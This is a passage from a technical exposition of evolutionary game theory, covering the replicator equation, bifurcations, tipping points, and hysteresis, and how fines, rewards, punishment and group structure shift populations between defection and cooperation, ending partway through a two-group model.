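# Phase Transitions and Tipping Points in Evolutionary Games

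## The replicator equation and what counts as a critical threshold

An evolutionary game is a mathematical model of a population whose members behave in different ways, and whose behaviour shifts over time towards whatever earns the highest reward. The subject began in 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price showed that selection acting on individuals could explain why fighting animals often avoid seriously harming each other. Biologists now use such models to study microbes and cancer cells, and social scientists use them to study cooperation and conventions. The members of the population don't have to reason, because a behaviour spreads when its carriers leave more offspring or when others copy them.

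A *strategy* is a type of behaviour, such as cooperating or cheating. Its *population share* is the fraction of the population that uses it. Its *payoff* is the average reward its users earn, which depends on whom they meet and therefore on the shares of all the strategies. Payoffs in turn change the shares, and this feedback can make a population respond very unevenly to outside pressure. A cost may rise for a long time with no visible effect until it passes a particular value, when a cooperative population collapses into universal cheating or a settled mixture of behaviours starts to cycle. Physicists call such an event a phase transition, mathematicians call it a bifurcation, and ecologists talk about tipping points, though these overlapping terms do not mean the same thing.

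### The replicator equation

Maynard Smith and Price had defined an *evolutionarily stable* state, roughly one that a small group of deviants cannot displace. The definition left open how a population moves when it is somewhere else. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied the motion. Suppose that nᵢ individuals use strategy i, that offspring behave like their parents, and that the payoff fᵢ is the rate at which the group grows, so that dnᵢ/dt = fᵢnᵢ. The whole population then grows at the average payoff f̄. Differentiating the share xᵢ = nᵢ/N, where N is the total, gives

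dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄).

Under the replicator equation, a strategy gains share when it earns more than the population average, in proportion to the gap. The equation got its name a few years after it was introduced. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, note that the same formula had already appeared in population genetics and the study of chemical networks. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, call it the field's most widely used equation.

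The equation idealises the population as mixed, meaning that anyone may meet anyone, and infinitely large, so that chance averages out. Because the growth of each strategy includes its share xᵢ as a factor, a strategy with share zero stays at zero. Current work keeps this feature. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (2026), a study of groups that face a shared danger, starts from the standard equation and notes that an absent strategy cannot appear spontaneously.

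With only two strategies, one number describes the population: the share x of strategy 1. The average payoff is x times the payoff of 1 plus (1 − x) times the payoff of 2, and a line of algebra turns the equation into

dx/dt = x(1 − x) [payoff of 1 − payoff of 2].

If players meet in pairs, the bracket equals (1 − x)B + xC, which is linear in x. Here B is what a player gains by using strategy 1 instead of 2 against a user of strategy 2, and C is the same gain against a user of strategy 1. These games fall into four types, including the prisoner's dilemma, depending on the signs of B and C.

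### Rest points, stability and basins

A rest point is a population state that does not change. In the two-strategy equation, x = 0 and x = 1 are always rest points because only one strategy is present there. If B and C have opposite signs, there is a third rest point, a mixture at x = B/(B − C), where both strategies earn the same payoff.

A rest point is stable if small disturbances die out. For a single variable, this depends on the slope of dx/dt at the point. If the slope is negative, a population pushed slightly above the point declines and one pushed slightly below it rises, so both return. If the slope is positive, both move away. The slope is B at x = 0 and −C at x = 1. With more strategies, stability depends on the eigenvalues, which are the rates at which disturbances grow or shrink along particular directions. The rest point is stable when all of them have negative real parts.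 Complex eigenvalues mean that the population spirals in or out.

In a choice between two incompatible messaging standards, suppose two users of standard 1 who meet earn 3 each, two users of standard 2 earn 1 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. Then B = −1 and C = 3, and the mixed rest point is at x = 1/4. If 20% of people start on standard 1, they earn 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average while the others earn 0.8, so their share falls, at an initial rate of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 per unit of time. If 30% start on standard 1, they earn 0.9 while the others earn 0.7, so their share rises. The slope of the replicator equation's right-hand side is −1 at x = 0, −3 at x = 1 and +0.75 at x = 1/4, which confirms that the first two rest points are stable and the mixed one is unstable.

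The *basin of attraction* of a stable outcome is the set of starting states that lead to it. Here the basin of standard 2 runs from 0 to 25% and that of standard 1 from 25% to 100%, so a population that starts at 20% ends up with standard 2 even though standard 1 is three times as good. *Equilibrium Selection in Replicator Equations Using Adaptive-Gain Control* (2024) describes this pattern for coordination games in general. The population is *bistable*, meaning that the same payoffs allow two stable outcomes and the starting state determines which one it reaches.

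Stability depends on timing as well as payoffs. Taylor and Jonker also wrote a version of their equation for separate generations, in which the whole population updates at once. They found a three-strategy game whose balanced mixture is stable in continuous time but not in discrete time, where each generation overshoots. A threshold derived from the replicator equation therefore applies to populations that change gradually, with overlapping generations.

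### Bifurcations

Now let the payoff of a matched pair on standard 1 vary, and call it r. The boundary between the basins sits at 1/(1 + r). At r = 3 it is 25%, at r = 1 it is 50%, and as r shrinks towards zero it creeps up to 100%. At r = 0 the unstable mixture runs into the rest point at x = 1. Below zero the mixture has left the range of possible shares, x = 1 has become unstable, and every mixed population ends up on standard 2. A change of this kind in the rest points or cycles of an equation is a *bifurcation*, and the parameter value at which it happens, here r = 0, is a *critical threshold*. Three types recur in evolutionary games. Each has a one-line model, with μ for the parameter and its threshold at μ = 0:

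- **Transcritical bifurcation**, or exchange of stabilities: dx/dt = x(μ − x). The rest points 0 and μ pass through each other and swap stability. The messaging game does this at r = 0.
- **Fold**, or saddle-node: dx/dt = μ − x². For positive μ there is a stable rest point at √μ and an unstable one at −√μ. They merge at μ = 0, and for negative μ there are none.
- **Hopf bifurcation**: dρ/dt = ρ(μ − ρ²), where ρ is the distance from a rest point around which the state is circling. For negative μ the oscillations shrink to nothing. For positive μ they settle into a cycle of radius √μ.

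In *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* (1980), Zeeman turned the study of such changes into a research programme by asking which game dynamics keep the same pattern when payoffs change slightly. He asked because nobody can measure animals' payoffs exactly, so a model whose behaviour changes in kind when a payoff moves from 1 to 1.001 is a poor guide to them. He called a game stable if every sufficiently small change to its payoff table leaves the pattern of trajectories the same, up to stretching and bending. He conjectured that stable games are dense, meaning that every game has stable games arbitrarily close to it, and that each number of strategies allows only finitely many stable patterns. If a pattern and its reversal count as the same, two strategies allow two stable patterns, one in which the same strategy always wins and one with a mixed rest point. For three strategies he expected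 19, a figure that Hofbauer and Sigmund confirm in their survey. Critical thresholds are the payoffs at the borders between these patterns.

Zeeman also proved that folds cannot occur in games with a fixed payoff table. A fold needs two mixed rest points that merge and disappear. With two strategies, the payoff difference is linear in x, so it crosses zero at most once. With more strategies, every point on the line between two interior rest points is also a rest point, so a game never has two isolated interior rest points that could merge.

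Folds become possible when payoffs themselves depend on the state of the population. Helbing and Lozano (2009), in *On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, give an example. Cooperators are at a disadvantage, but the group rewards mutual cooperation or punishes those who exploit cooperators, and it relaxes this pressure as cooperation spreads. In the simplest case cooperating always costs 1, K measures the strength of the pressure, and the share x of cooperators follows

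dx/dt = x(1 − x) [2Kx(1 − x) − 1].

The product x(1 − x) is at most 1/4, so for K below 2 the bracket is negative and cooperation dies out. At K = 2 a rest point appears at x = 1/2, and it splits in two as K increases. At K = 8/3 the two are an unstable point at 1/4 and a stable one at 3/4, so a population that starts with more than a quarter cooperators ends with three quarters. Universal defection stays stable at every K, with the same slope as before, so checking only the stability of the old rest points would miss this threshold.

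Zeeman showed that a game with a fixed payoff table needs at least four strategies for a Hopf bifurcation to produce a lasting cycle, correcting a claim by Taylor and Jonker. His four-strategy example, which he credits to Karl Sigmund and co-workers, models four chemicals, each of which helps the next to form. As the example's parameter passes zero, the steady mixture gives way to a small cycle shaped like the seam on a tennis ball.

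### Phase transitions

The vocabulary of phase transitions comes from physics, where a phase is a form of matter, such as ice or liquid water, and a phase transition is a change from one to another. The *control parameter* is the quantity the experimenter varies, such as temperature or a magnetic field, and the *order parameter* is the quantity used to measure the resulting change. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, uses the magnet as his main example. Below a critical temperature the atomic spins line up, and the magnetisation jumps to the opposite direction as the outside field passes through zero. This is a *discontinuous*, or first-order, transition. The jump gets smaller as the temperature rises and disappears at the critical point, where the transition is *continuous*.

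Helbing and Lozano apply phase transitions to games by taking the long-run share of cooperators as the order parameter and the payoffs as control parameters. In the messaging game, if everyone starts with standard 1, its share stays at 100% as r falls from 3 to just above zero, then drops to 0%, so the transition is discontinuous. In Zeeman's example of an exchange of stabilities, a player of strategy 1 who meets strategy 2 earns 1, a player of strategy 2 who meets strategy 1 earns ε, and players of the same strategy earn nothing from each other. Strategy 2 disappears when ε is negative, but when ε is positive its long-run share is ε/(1 + ε), which is about 9% at ε = 0.1 and 20% at ε = 0.25. This transition is continuous because the share rises gradually from zero.

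Both are transcritical bifurcations, but only the messaging game involves a jump, because of where the population finds its next stable state. In Zeeman's example the new stable state grows out of the old one, whereas in the messaging game the only remaining stable state lies at the far end of the scale. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Populations with Conflicting Interactions* (2009) characterises a discontinuous transition in this way, as one where stable points appear or vanish in remote places.

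Strictly speaking, a finite system has no phase transitions. Kadanoff argued this for a magnet, whose thermodynamic quantities come from a sum with one smooth, positive term for each possible arrangement of the spins. A finite sum of such terms is smooth, so the quantities can't jump. In a small magnet, the magnetisation passes smoothly through zero as the field reverses. The change gets steeper with more atoms, but it becomes a jump only in the infinite limit. Physicists took a while to accept this. At a meeting in 1937, the audience could not agree whether the standard theory could produce a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote. *Less is Different* (2011) notes that the case for the infinite limit is not a rigorous theorem, and that some physicists are developing a theory of transitions in finite systems.

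The replicator equation assumes an infinite population, so its thresholds are exact numbers. *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics* (2008) derives the equation from random events in a population of size N and finds that the first correction is of order 1/√N. This is roughly one percentage point among 10,000 people and ten among 100. A town of 100 that starts with 30% on standard 1, five points above the boundary, could easily end up on standard 2 by chance.

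Models in which players interact only with neighbours also need large populations, which researchers simulate on a grid. According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), precise results require grids 400 to 7,200 sites wide (160,000 to 52 million players), depending partly on how close the parameters are to a transition. The same review reports that in most continuous transitions in these models, the share of the vanishing strategy grows as the 0.584th power of the distance from the threshold. In Zeeman's mixed population the share grows in proportion to that distance, so a strategy on a grid increases much more steeply just past the threshold for survival.

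Not all authors use "phase transition" in the strict sense. *Redefining Fitness* (2025), for instance, uses the term for the point at which terms in a fitness formula change sign, which in a replicator equation is a bifurcation. The looser usage does little harm as long as the population is large and the order parameter is clear.

### Two meanings of "tipping point"

Two numbers in the messaging game could each be called its tipping point. One is 25%, a *population share* at fixed payoffs. If slightly more people than that use standard 1, the rest adopt it unaided. Hofbauer and Sigmund call such a share the invasion barrier when a new strategy has to exceed it to spread. The other is r = 0, a *parameter value*. If the payoff r falls below 0, standard 1 dies out however many people use it. Helbing and Lozano's group-pressure game also has both kinds of threshold. The parameter value is K =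 2, and above it the unstable rest point gives the share of cooperators that a group must exceed for cooperation to spread. The distinction matters for choosing an intervention, because recruiting people moves the population relative to the barrier, whereas a subsidy or a fine moves the barrier.

Ecologists mostly use "critical threshold" to mean the parameter value. In *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) start from the common definition of a tipping point as a state in which a small change in parameters can change the system greatly, and note that many authors also require the change to be abrupt and irreversible. The baseline among the seven mechanisms they list is tipping by bifurcation, in which a parameter drifts slowly past its threshold, the stable state disappears or loses its stability, and the system must move to another state.

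Noise can do the same without any parameter change, by pushing the system over the edge of its basin. This gets easier as a fold approaches, because the stable state and the edge move closer together. In the group-pressure game with K = 8/3, noise would have to lower the share of cooperators by 50 percentage points to cause a collapse. With K = 2.1, where the two rest points lie at about 61% and 39%, a drop of 22 points is enough. Hastings and colleagues treat a single large shock as closely related to noise.

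The most important remaining mechanism here is rapid change in conditions. The system may not have time to follow its moving stable state and can end up in the basin of another, even though the original state never lost its stability. Hastings and colleagues describe a critical rate of change above which this happens. *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026), a predator-prey study, stresses that linear stability analysis cannot detect it, because eigenvalues describe the system at fixed parameters and contain no information about how fast those parameters change. Not every bistable game is at risk. In the group-pressure game, the stable share of cooperators is always above one half and the edge of its basin is always below, so no change in K, however fast, can leave the population outside that basin as long as K stays above 2.

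Hastings and colleagues also point out that a system past its threshold may still recover if the parameter returns quickly enough. If K stays at 1.9, cooperators die out, but near x = 1/2 their share shrinks by only 0.0125 per unit of time. If K returns to 8/3 before the share falls to a quarter, cooperation recovers by itself.

*Hysteresis* means that a change happens at one parameter value and is undone at another. Cooperation in this game collapses when K falls below 2. Once everyone defects, raising K back to 2.1 does not restore cooperation, because the share of cooperators would first have to exceed 39%. If chance or experimentation occasionally produces 5% cooperators, K has to reach about 10.5 before the basin of defection is small enough for cooperation to spread.

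The standard numerical test for hysteresis is to sweep the parameter slowly up and then down. *Evolution of cooperation and consistent personalities in public goods games* (2020) does this for a model in which the population plays two games and cycles instead of settling down, sweeping one of the return parameters from 2.8 to 3.3 and back. Over part of that range below the transition, two cycles are stable, one with few people who cooperate in both games and one with many. Which cycle the population follows depends on its history.

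## When fines or higher returns turn defection into cooperation

An authority can encourage cooperation by fining defectors or rewarding cooperators, and a joint project can also become more productive without intervention. In a mixed population with two actions, all these changes act through the payoff differences B and C. Everyone ends up defecting if both are negative and cooperating if both are positive. Which of them changes sign first determines whether cooperation arrives gradually or in a jump, and whether it survives when the incentive weakens again.

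### Four games on one map

Four payoffs describe a meeting between two players. Two cooperators each earn R (the reward), and two defectors each earn P (the punishment). A defector who meets a cooperator earns T (the temptation) and leaves the cooperator with S (the sucker's payoff). If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator earns xR + (1 − x)S on average and a defector earns xT + (1 − x)P. The replicator equation becomes

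dx/dt = x(1 − x) [(1 − x)B + xC], with B = S − P and C = R − T.

Adding the same amount to all four payoffs changes neither B nor C, and multiplying all four payoffs by a positive number changes only the speed of evolution. Hauert (2003) can therefore fix R = 1 and P = 0 in *2×2 games* without losing generality.

Helbing and Johansson (2010), in *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions*, draw the possible outcomes as a map with B and C as its axes. Each quadrant is a different game:

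| Game | B | C | Order of payoffs | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | − | − | T > R > P > S | Everyone defects |
| Snowdrift | + | − | T > R > S > P | Cooperators and defectors coexist |
| Stag hunt | − | + | R > T > P > S | All cooperate or all defect, depending on the start |
| Harmony | + | + | R > T > S > P | Everyone cooperates |

The snowdrift game is named after two drivers stuck behind the same snowdrift. Each prefers that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In the stag hunt, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone, so hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter does too.

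When B and C have opposite signs, the mixed rest point is x = B/(B − C) = |B|/(|B| + |C|). The slope of dx/dt at this point is x(1 − x)(C − B). In a snowdrift game the slope is negative, so the mixture is stable. In a stag hunt it is positive, so the rest point is the boundary between the two basins of attraction.

### One fine, two dilemmas

Suppose an authority charges every defector a fine φ, whether their partner cooperates or defects. T and P fall by φ, so B and C rise by φ, and the game moves diagonally across the map towards harmony. It passes through the snowdrift or stag hunt quadrant, depending on where it started.

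A player in a prisoner's dilemma has two reasons to defect. One is greed: exploiting a cooperator pays T − R more than cooperating. The other is fear: cooperating with a defector costs P − S. Take T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so that greed is worth 2 and fear is worth 1. Call this the greed dilemma. With the fine, B = φ − 1 and C = φ − 2. Below φ = 1 both are negative and the fine achieves nothing. Between 1 and 2 the game is a snowdrift, and the stable share of cooperators is

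(φ − 1) / [(φ − 1) + (2 − φ)] = φ − 1.

A fine of 1.25 therefore produces 25% cooperators, and a fine of 1.5 produces 50%. At φ = 1.5, a cooperator earns 1.5 on average, the same as a defector, who earns 3 and pays the 1.5 fine. From φ = 2, everyone cooperates. If the authority lowers the fine again, the share of cooperators falls along the same line.

When T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −1, greed is 1 and fear is 2, so the game is a fear dilemma. The fine gives B = φ − 2 and C = φ − 1, and between φ = 1 and φ = 2 the game is a stag hunt whose basins meet at x = 2 − φ. A population of defectors with a few cooperators hardly changes as the fine rises to 1.9, but switches to full cooperation at φ = 2. If the fine then falls, cooperation lasts until φ = 1, because a lone defector among cooperators gains only 1 before the fine. The two dilemmas need the same fine for full cooperation, but only the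 fear dilemma has hysteresis.

Random fluctuations can trigger the switch early. At φ = 1.9, cooperators take over if their share of the population exceeds 10%, but at φ = 1.5 it must exceed half. When greed and fear are equal, B and C change sign at the same fine, and the population jumps from defection to cooperation without hysteresis.

Hysteresis can make the effect of a temporary policy permanent. In the fear dilemma, an authority can raise the fine above 2, wait, and then lower it to 1.1, and nobody pays the remaining fine because nobody defects. Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, showed a stronger version for players who favour better options but don't always choose the best one. Gradually imposing a separate tax rate on each player, then gradually removing the taxes, can move the players from a poor equilibrium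 to one that is better for all of them.

### Selecting, displacing and creating rest points

A prisoner's dilemma has two rest points, universal defection and universal cooperation. Helbing and Lozano classify the ways out of the dilemma by how each one affects these two points.

In *equilibrium selection* the two rest points stay where they are, but their stability changes. Both fines work this way, since the slope is B at universal defection and −C at universal cooperation. Helbing and Lozano connect this case to known biological mechanisms. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, so that B and C both equal −1. If players meet relatives, each has a stake in the other's payoff, and B and C rise together. Both become positive once the degree of relatedness exceeds 1/3, and the population jumps straight to cooperation. If instead the same two players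 may meet again, and cooperators stop helping a partner who has defected, only C rises. It becomes positive once the probability of another meeting exceeds 1/3, but B stays at −1, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Cooperators then need an initial share of 50% to spread if that probability is 1/2, and about 6% if it is 0.9.

Helbing and Lozano also describe a route through snowdrift and harmony to the stag hunt, which time-dependent taxes could produce. In the greed dilemma, an authority could first fine all defection 2.5, which raises B to 1.5 and C to 0.5, so everyone comes to cooperate. It could then drop the fine for defecting against a defector but keep the one for exploiting a cooperator, which returns B to −1 and leaves C at 0.5. Universal cooperation remains stable, although these final rules would never have led a population of defectors to cooperate.

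*Equilibrium displacement* moves the old rest points. With random mutation, for example, every player also switches action at random at a rate μ. The equation then gains a term μ(1 − 2x), which is positive at x = 0 and negative at x = 1, so neither is still a rest point. In the greed dilemma without a fine, μ = 0.1 holds the share of cooperators at about 8%. In *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives*, Balabanova, Duong and Han (2025) proved for a group version of the dilemma that raising the mutation rate alone increases this share but always leaves it below one half.

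Mutation changes the thresholds that selection produces. In the fear dilemma with μ = 0.01, near-universal defection disappears in a fold when the fine rises to about 1.81 instead of 2, and near-universal cooperation disappears when the fine falls to about 1.19 instead of 1. The hysteresis shrinks as μ grows and is gone at μ = 1/8. When people try the other action more often, a smaller fine is enough to end widespread defection, but a larger fine is needed to sustain cooperation.

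In *equilibrium creation* new rest points appear while the old ones keep both their positions and their eigenvalues. Helbing and Lozano's group pressure does this. It adds 2K(1 − x) to C, by rewarding mutual cooperation or punishing exploitation, and leaves B alone. Near universal defection the pressure has no effect because hardly anyone meets a cooperator. Near universal cooperation it has faded away. Both ends of the scale therefore behave exactly as in the original dilemma, and only the middle changes. The new rest points satisfy

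2K = |B|/x + |C|/(1 − x).

The right-hand side is at least (√|B| + √|C|)², so the fold occurs at K = (√|B| + √|C|)²/2. This is K = 2 when |B| = |C| = 1 and about 2.9 in the greed dilemma, where the new rest point appears at 41% cooperators. At K = 4 in the same game, the boundary drops to 18% and the stable share rises to 70%. As K grows without limit, the boundary approaches zero and almost any starting share leads to nearly full cooperation, although universal defection remains stable, with the same negative eigenvalue.

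The three classes overlap. When a fine creates a snowdrift game, it destabilises defection and also brings a new mixed rest point into the range of possible shares of cooperators. Helbing and Lozano list such routes under more than one heading.

### Public goods and the size of the group

The public goods game models dilemmas among more than two people. Each of N players decides whether to pay 1 into a common pot, which the organiser multiplies by r and divides equally among all N, including those who paid nothing. A player gets back r/N for each unit they pay in, as *Positive interactions may decrease cooperation in social dilemma experiments* sets out, so contributing changes their own payoff by r/N − 1 whatever the others do. This is a gain only if r exceeds N. With five players and r = 3, each unit returns 0.60. If all five contribute, each earns 2, but any one of them could earn 0.40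 more by keeping the money while the others contribute.

The replicator equation is now dx/dt = x(1 − x)(r/N − 1). B and C are equal, so they change sign together at r = N, where the long-run share of contributors jumps from 0 to 100%. At exactly r = N, every mixture is a rest point. This threshold depends on contributors getting a share of their own contribution. In *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation*, Sasaki (2013) analyses a variant in which each contribution goes only to the other players, so no multiplier makes contributing worthwhile.

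Sasaki adds an authority that spends a budget of δ per player, or Nδ per group, either on penalties that the defectors in the group share or on rewards that the cooperators share. Contributing costs c. A lone defector among cooperators suffers the entire penalty Nδ, while in a group of defectors each suffers only δ, so penalties give C = Nδ − c and B = δ − c. Once δ exceeds c/N, C is positive and full cooperation is stable, but defection also remains stable until δ reaches c. With rewards, a lone cooperator collects Nδ, while in a group of cooperators each collects δ, so B turns positive first and the result is a stable mixture. With N = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.4, penalties sustain 100% cooperation if the population starts with more than 64% cooperators, and lead to universal defection otherwise. The same budget spent on rewards produces 36% cooperators from any mixed start. These results assume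 that everyone has to take part. If players can stay out, the three strategies can beat each other in a circle.

Balabanova and colleagues added random switching to a similar model with the ordinary sharing rule. With rewards alone, the population has a single rest point. With penalties alone it can have three, two of them stable, and rest points appear and vanish through fold bifurcations. When the budget is large enough, penalties produce more cooperation than rewards. An earlier study they review compared the incentives by the group's average payoff and found that rewards did better when players often make errors. Errors keep producing defectors, and each penalty lowers the group's total payoff, so a policy can maximise cooperation and still leave people worse off.

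Laboratory groups behave only partly as these models predict. Dong, Zhang and Tao (2016), in *The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game*, report that institutional rewards and penalties both reduce free-riding, and that penalties have the stronger effect. The models predict this ranking correctly, but people on the whole do not play the predicted strategies. The paper also reports that self-interest and the behaviour of others were enough to explain how contributions changed, and that people on average did not react to having been rewarded or punished. Values such as δ = c/N are therefore weak predictions of the budget at which a real group would switch to cooperation.

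### A fixed prize for cooperators

Rewards can also produce thresholds and hysteresis. In *The Shared Reward Dilemma* (2007), Cuesta, Jiménez and colleagues have group members play a prisoner's dilemma with one another and split a fixed prize among the cooperators. With two players and a prize ρ, a lone cooperator receives all of it and two cooperators receive half each, so B rises by ρ and C by ρ/2. In the greed dilemma, this produces a snowdrift game between ρ = 1 and ρ = 4. In the fear dilemma, B and C both change sign at ρ = 2, so the population jumps to cooperation without hysteresis, whereas a fine in the same dilemma produces a wide hysteresis loop.

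Groups of three or more behave differently from pairs because the prize per cooperator falls along a curve as cooperators become more common. The payoff difference between cooperators and defectors can then be zero at two different shares of cooperators, which makes folds possible. If the ratio of greed to fear is at least 1/2, cooperation rises smoothly with the prize until it is complete, but if the ratio is below 1/2, cooperation jumps.

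Suppose the ratio is 1/4, the group is very large, and a prize of 1 is the smallest that keeps full cooperation stable. As the prize rises, the share of cooperators grows to 1/3 at a prize of 1 and to 2/3 at a prize of 4/3. At 4/3 the mixed state meets the boundary of its basin and vanishes, and the population jumps to full cooperation. If the prize then shrinks, everyone keeps cooperating until it is back at 1, where the share drops to 1/3. After the jump, the organiser could cut the prize by almost a quarter without losing any cooperators. Cuesta and colleagues stress that raising the prize may not lead to full cooperation until the prize passes the jump point, even though full cooperation would already be stable.

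### When the players punish each other

So far an outside authority has paid for the incentives. If the players punish each other instead, the punishers bear a cost. Helbing and Johansson assume that a cooperator who meets a defector always punishes. The fine lowers T and so raises C, but the cost of punishing lowers S and so lowers B. The prisoner's dilemma can therefore only become a stag hunt, which happens when the fine exceeds the initial |C|. Because B stays negative, a lone cooperator cannot invade, however large the fine. In the greed dilemma, a fine of 3 that costs the punisher 1 gives B = −2 and C = 1, so cooperation spreads only if more than two thirds of players cooperate at the start. A fine of 20 at the same cost reduces this threshold to 10%.

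Hintze and Adami (2015), in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, studied the same problem in the public goods game. In their model β is the total fine that a defector pays if all the others in the group punish, and γ is a punisher's total cost if all the others defect. If cooperators punish with probability π and defectors never do, a cooperator's advantage over a defector is

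r/N − 1 + βπx − γπ(1 − x).

At x = 1 this is positive when r > N(1 − βπ), and at x = 0 it is negative when r < N(1 + γπ). The population is bistable between these two values of r. With N = 5, β = 0.8, γ = 0.2 and cooperators who punish half the time, the bistable range is r = 3 to r = 5.5. The boundary between the basins lies at 60% cooperators for r = 4, 40% for r = 4.5 and 20% for r = 5. Punishment thus keeps established cooperation stable at multipliers well below the old threshold of 5, but it also keeps defection stable between 5 and 5.5. *Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026) derives a boundary of the same form for groups in which every cooperator punishes.

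To test the theory, Hintze and Adami simulated 1,024 individuals, each playing with four randomly chosen others. Each individual had two genes, one setting its probability of cooperating and the other its probability of punishing. In each round, offspring of the more successful individuals replaced 2% of the population, and each gene had a 2% chance of mutating to a random value. A run lasted 500,000 rounds, or about 10,000 generations.

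When everyone punishes with the same fixed probability p, cooperators and defectors bear the same cost of punishing, so the cost cancels and only the fine affects the threshold. The predicted threshold is r = 5(1 − 0.8p), and the simulated thresholds agreed with it. Without punishment, cooperation passed one half very close to r = 5. When everyone always punished, the threshold fell to about 1.

When punishment could evolve, the population defected at r = 3. At r = 4 it cooperated about 70% of the time and punished about 20% of the time, and at r = 5 it cooperated almost always. The critical multiplier was about 4.15. At that value, the formula gives a punishment probability of 21%, so fairly rare punishment accounts for the whole drop in the critical multiplier from 5.

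Hintze and Adami then raised r slowly and lowered it again, averaging over 100 runs. Cooperation gave way to defection at about 4.15 as r fell, but the population kept defecting well past that value as r rose. Judging by the payoffs, this is probably because punishers gain nothing in a population of defectors, so the punishment gene falls towards zero and the few cooperators who appear by mutation rarely punish. Their threshold is therefore close to the old value of 5. A much smaller gap between the upward and downward paths appeared even without punishment, where the replicator equation predicts none. This gap may reflect a lag, since selection is very weak near r = 5 and the population responds slowly.

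### What a finite population adds

A finite population can leave its basin by chance even when the parameters stay fixed. Hintze and Adami compare this to supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point until a large enough crystal happens to form. Physicists call such a state *metastable*, meaning that it survives small disturbances but not sufficiently large ones. In the game, the crystal corresponds to a group of punishing cooperators that happens to exceed the boundary share.

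Random fluctuations among 1,024 individuals are on the order of 3 percentage points, or about 30 individuals. At r = 4.5, with cooperators who punish half the time, the boundary is at 40%, or about 410 individuals. Random fluctuations are therefore unlikely to cause an escape from defection until the boundary has fallen to a few per cent, which is consistent with the long delay on the upward path.

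Cooperation can also collapse when neither r nor the fine changes. Once nearly everyone cooperates, there are few defectors left to punish, so cooperators who would punish earn almost the same as those who would not. In the replicator equation without mutation, any mixture of the two is a rest point. In a finite population, chance alone decides which type leaves more offspring, so the mixture *drifts*. Full cooperation is stable only if cooperators would punish defectors often enough, which at r = 4.5 means at least one time in eight. If the willingness to punish drifts below that, a few defectors can spread and cooperation collapses. Hintze and Adami argue that punishers then regain their advantage and drive the defectors out again, so periods of cooperation and defection should follow each other closely near the critical multiplier. This is an inference from the mechanism, since their published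 curves average over many runs and don't show individual switches.

Mutation blurs the jump at the threshold. In simulations without punishment, cooperation rises gradually around r = 5. At r = 5 itself, selection favours neither action, and random mutation holds the average probability of cooperating at one half. The rise gets steeper as the fixed punishment probability increases. Hintze and Adami attribute the blurring to both mutation and the finite population, and expect larger populations to come closer to the sudden jump in the equation.

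## Two groups with opposite preferences

In the games so far, everybody agreed on which behaviour was cooperative. Groups with different languages, religions or business customs may disagree, so that behaviour one group finds considerate can seem uncooperative to the other. Helbing and Johansson modelled this by giving each of two groups its own preferred behaviour and letting everyone interact, within and across groups. The signs of B and C still sort the games into four types, but the outcomes differ from those of a single group. When B and C have opposite signs, there are three further thresholds, two of which depend on the strength of each group.

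### Two coupled equations

Group 1 prefers behaviour 1 and group 2 prefers behaviour 2. When two partners behave alike, each earns R if their group prefers that behaviour and P if it does not, with R > P. When partners behave differently, a person who follows their preference earns S and a person who goes against it earns T. B and C are now the gains from following one's preference. B applies when the partner uses the behaviour the person does not prefer, and C applies when the partner uses the one the person prefers.

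Let p be the share of group 1 that uses behaviour 1, and q the share of group 2 that uses behaviour 2. Both numbers count people who act on their own preference. The parameter f is the weight, or "power", of group 1, in the simplest case its share of all people. Group 2 has weight 1 − f, and group 1 is the stronger one, so f > 1/2. Because everyone meets everyone, payoffs depend only on the total share of behaviour 1,

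X = fp + (1 − f)(1 − q).

People imitate successful members of their own group only, since copying someone with opposite tastes would make little sense. The replicator equations are

dp/dt = p(1 − p) [(1 − X)B + XC]

dq/dt = q(1 − q) [XB + (1 − X)C].

The first bracket is the one from the single-group equation, with X in place of x, and the second is its mirror image. They always add up to B + C, so if one group is indifferent between the two behaviours, the other group's advantage from following its own preference is B + C.

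As in a single group, unanimous states are always rest points. There are now four of them, and their eigenvalues are the two brackets, with a minus sign wherever the share is 1:

| (p, q) | What people do | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Each group uses the other's preferred behaviour | fB + (1 − f)C and (1 − f)B + fC |
| (1, 1) | Each group uses its own | −(1 − f)B − fC and −fB − (1 − f)C |
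| (1, 0) | Everyone uses behaviour 1 | −C and B |
| (0, 1) | Everyone uses behaviour 2 | B and −C |

If B and C have opposite signs, there are also rest points on the edges, where one group is unanimous and the other is mixed. At a rest point where group 1 is mixed, X equals x₀ = |B|/(|B| + |C|), the mixed share of the single-group game. The eigenvalue for changes within group 1 is f p(1 − p)(C − B). The other eigenvalue is the growth rate of dissent in group 2, which is B + C if q = 0 and −(B + C) if q = 1. Both groups can be mixed at a rest point only if B + C = 0.

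### Four outcomes

If B and C are both negative, both brackets are negative in every state, and the population ends at (0, 0). Helbing and Johansson call this the breakdown of cooperation. Everybody abandons their preferred behaviour because the temptation T exceeds R, so the two groups swap behaviours. The groups' relative power and the rate at which they meet do not affect this outcome.

If both are positive, the population ends at (1, 1). Each group chooses its preferred behaviour, and the two behaviours coexist as *subcultures*.

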